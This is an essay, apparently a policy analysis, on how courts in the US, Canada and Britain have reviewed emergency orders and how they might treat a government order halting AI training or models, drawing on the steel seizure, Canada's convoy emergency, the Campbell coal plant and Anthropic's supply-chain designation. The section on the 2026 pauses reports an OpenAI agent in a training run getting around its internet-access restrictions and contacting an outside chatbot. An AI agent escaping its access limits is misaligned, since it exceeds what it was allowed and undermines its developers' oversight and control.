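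The bills now before Congress could also affect this test. A kill-switch bill that never leaves committee is very weak evidence of what Congress wants. But if Congress debated and rejected a shutdown power, or passed one that excluded training, a president who ordered a training halt anyway would be in a legal position closer to Truman's.

### Canada: 23 months

Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, against protesters who were blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings with trucks. It was the first use of the Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The measures restricted public gatherings and required banks to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved. The government ended the emergency nine days later.

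The Federal Court ruled on January 23, 2024, that invoking the Emergencies Act had been unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed on January 16, 2026, according to the Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*. Both courts also found violations of constitutional rights, including freedom of expression. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the government's appeal, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*.

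The appeal judges found that ministers had no reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed. They based this partly on the information ministers had at the time, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). If a government used an emergency law to halt AI, evidence that turned up a week later might prove that the model had been dangerous, but it might not help the government show that it had good reason to act when it did.

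The ruling came almost two years after the police had cleared the streets, too late to stop the government. It may still influence the next government that considers using the Act, because ministers now know that judges will check whether there was an emergency.

### The Campbell plant: 16 months, and a seventh order

On May 23, 2025, a week before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. Michigan and others asked the department to reconsider and got no answer by the legal deadline, which allowed them to go to court. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 3–0 against the department, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026).

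By then the order had been expired for more than a year. The judges cited this as a reason to cancel it outright, since canceling it would not disrupt anything, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The department had kept the plant open by issuing new orders. In mid-November, despite the ruling, it issued a seventh and asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear it, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*.

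A government could use the same method against an AI company by issuing a series of short halts. Each would expire before judges could rule on it, and a ruling against one would not automatically cancel later ones. This creates a serious risk of abuse, and it weakens the complaint that emergency orders are easy to block.

The court's reasoning also bears on precautionary halts. It held that the department can use its emergency power only when a risk to the grid calls for an immediate federal response, though the harm itself can be years away. The judges gave the example of a nuclear plant deteriorating so badly that it would risk a serious outage in three years unless somebody acted at once. The ruling therefore does not support an AI developer's argument that an emergency requires imminent harm. A government lawyer could use the example to defend halting a training run whose weights would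 soon be impossible to recall, although the case concerned only the electricity statute.

The judges did want details. The department had relied on the "mere possibility" of a power shortage, without saying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it would happen. Tests might show how much damage a model could do, but rarely when the damage would occur. Officials ordering a halt would therefore need to explain why they had to act now, for example because the developer planned to release the model on Friday.

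Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its own powers, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret statutes for themselves. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) concludes that judges will now assess independently whether an emergency is genuine. It lists more than 40 similar orders and extensions that could face challenges.

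### Anthropic's designation: 27 days to win, seven months to lose

Anthropic got its first ruling much faster. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The company sued in March, arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

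On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government action until the court decides the case. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had not given it notice or a chance to respond, and had ignored the procedure in the law it cited, as Defense One (2026) reported. She delayed the injunction for a week so the government could appeal.

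The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left officials free to take any lawful action they could have taken before February 27, so the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. If a judge suspended a badly drafted AI halt on similar terms, officials could try again with a better order or a different legal power.

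The government might not need to try again, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the second designation separately in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, three judges there refused to suspend it but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

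The two courts then reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Lin permanently set aside the first designation, calling the government's supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its security concerns, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

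Much of the difference came from the statutes' wording. The first requires a risk that an "adversary" will commit sabotage or subversion, and Judge Lin decided that a company openly enforcing its contract was not doing that. The second covers manipulation of a product by "any person". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the D.C. Circuit's majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

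Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

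The second designation is still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". Officials planning an AI halt could likewise base the same order on two or three statutes. A company would then have to defeat the order under every statute, possibly in different courts, before it could restart its model.

### How a British court could quash emergency regulations

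A company in England could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash emergency regulations because ministers make them under powers that Parliament has limited. A judge can also quash the regulations for violating human rights, because the Civil Contingencies Act treats them as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, even if they change an Act of Parliament.

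The company might argue that there was no emergency, that no reasonable minister could have been satisfied that the conditions were met, or that closing a whole data center was disproportionate to the danger. Ministers couldn't use the regulations to prevent such a court challenge. When making the regulations, they must have regard to the importance of letting Parliament and the courts hold proceedings about them.

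When a court quashes regulations, they are normally treated as never having been valid, which could expose officials to claims over what they did under them. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have been able to delay a quashing order or make it apply only to the future. A judge who found a drafting mistake in an otherwise sensible AI halt could therefore give ministers a week or two to correct it while the system stayed off.

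A full hearing could easily take longer than the 30 days the regulations can last, so a developer would probably also ask for an interim order suspending them. The judge would weigh the developer's losses against the danger to the public, often with little time to study technical evidence. Those conditions usually favor the government in an emergency.

The first English Covid lockdown gives some idea of how long a full legal challenge takes, though ministers made those regulations under a different Act. The regulations took effect on March 26, 2020, and the businessman Simon Dolan argued that ministers had no power to make them. The Court of Appeal rejected his case on December 1, almost five months after ministers replaced the regulations.

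### Did the courts act in time?

The steel companies got their mills back soon enough for it to matter, and Anthropic won partial relief within weeks. The Canadian and Michigan rulings came after the original orders had ended. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's case about seven months after the designation. Even if Anthropic had won, that ruling would probably have come too late to prevent much of the damage, because the Pentagon had given its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

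Whether a court rules on an order while it is still in force seems to depend largely on how long the order lasts. Truman needed to hold the steel mills for as long as the pay dispute lasted, which gave the Supreme Court time to rule. Canada needed its emergency powers for only nine days. A halt meant to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals would probably achieve its purpose before any judge held a full hearing. A halt on a training run might have to last for months, which would give the developer a good chance of getting at least a preliminary ruling.

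That makes interim relief the main legal risk in the first weeks. Judge Lin granted it partly because of the harm to Anthropic's freedom of speech, while the D.C. Circuit refused it after treating the company's losses as mainly financial. Delaying a training run would also cause mostly financial loss, because the developer keeps its saved weights. Deleting the weights would be permanent, so a judge would be more likely to suspend an order requiring it. An order to lock the weights away would give nearly the same protection with less legal risk.

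A developer that won its lawsuit months later might recover little money, because the US government is immune from many claims for lost profits. However, the government generally has to pay for property it takes.

### What would help each side in court

Judges tend to be more cautious about overruling a government on security than on most other subjects. In the Anthropic case, two judges also treated uncertainty about the technology as a reason to let officials be careful. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer's lawyers might hope that doubts about what a model can do would instead count against a halt.

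This deference has limits. The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon, and Thayer (2026), writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Judge Lin's August decision. But he agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Free speech claims are the most unpredictable part of a company's case. A developer that had publicly criticized the government could argue that a halt was punishment for that criticism, and officials' social media posts might help prove it. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected this argument because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy. Officials who halted a model because it had broken into other companies' networks should be able to make a similar defense, as long as they had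 not recently attacked the developer in public.

Companies can also argue that an order needs clear statutory authority, as challengers did in the tariff case. This objection would be strongest against an American order that stretched the meaning of an old statutory term such as "allocate" or "delivery", and much weaker against British emergency regulations.

Weak evidence hurt the government in all three cases it lost in 2026. The Canadian appeal judges looked at what ministers had known in February 2022, Judge Lin found little in the Pentagon's file, and the Campbell judges found a possible shortage with no details. Even in a hurry, a government could record what the model did, who reported it, why a narrower order would not work and why the matter could not wait. It should also give the company this information. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's complaint about unfair procedure because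 the Pentagon had promptly given the company reasons and a chance to contest them. Commerce's letter about Fable 5 gave no details, and might have been harder to defend if Anthropic had sued.

A company with good lawyers could sue within hours and might get a long training halt suspended within weeks. But these cases offer little evidence that litigation would prevent the government from acting in an emergency, because the order took effect first in all of them.

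### Would a company obey while it sued?

A company can obey an order while suing to block it. The steel companies ran their mills for the government while they fought the seizure in court. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock expected Anthropic to do much the same if the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act. The company would probably have complied under protest, because defiance is a crime, and asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days.

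Often the company that receives the order complies, and others sue. Canadian banks froze the accounts, while civil liberties groups and protesters went to court. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and one of its customers sued. In Michigan, Consumers Energy carried out the order to its Campbell plant, while states and environmental groups challenged it.

That order reached Consumers Energy at the start of a holiday weekend, and the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices to comply, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. By November 2026, the company had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

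Consumers Energy had reasons to cooperate that an AI developer might not have. It can try to recover the cost of complying from electricity customers, though who should pay is still disputed. The Federal Power Act also protects companies from liability for obeying an emergency order, even if a court later cancels it. A developer that paused its training run would have no one to recover its costs from, and its competitors could overtake it during the pause. A cloud provider is more like the utility, because it could lose one customer's fees without losing its own competitive position in AI.

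### The pauses of August and September 2026

AI companies have also stopped some of their own work without an order. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

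On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press reported that the company would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

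Officials might have had trouble defending such a broad order as proportionate. OpenAI didn't have to persuade a judge, and its engineers knew which systems to stop. When a developer agrees there is a danger, officials may therefore achieve more, and sooner, by calling the company than by using a statute.

But both companies chose what to pause and for how long. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, then stopped a training run again less than four weeks later. The two runs may have been unrelated, but the sequence is a good reason to have someone outside the company check whether it is ready to restart. Without a legal power, officials could only ask the company to allow such a check.

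A company may comply with one government demand and resist another. In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, but in June it obeyed the Fable 5 letter within hours. The February demand would have made Anthropic help with something it considered wrong. The June order mainly cost it money, and it could work with officials to get the model back. An AI halt would usually look more like the June order, so Anthropic's refusal in February is weak evidence that a developer would defy a halt.

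Legal force would matter most when the developer doesn't believe there is a danger. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and July 2026 and let the cyber tests continue, so a voluntary request to stop might well have failed then. Legal force would also matter if a company feared that pausing alone would let a rival get ahead, or if the people running the model had stolen or adapted it and had no reputation to protect.

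An order could help even a company that wanted to stop. If the company stopped voluntarily, customers who were cut off might sue, and investors might ask why it had given up its lead. Officials could agree on the terms of a halt with the company and then issue them as a binding order. The company would be unlikely to sue over terms it had accepted, and it could not restart the model on its own.
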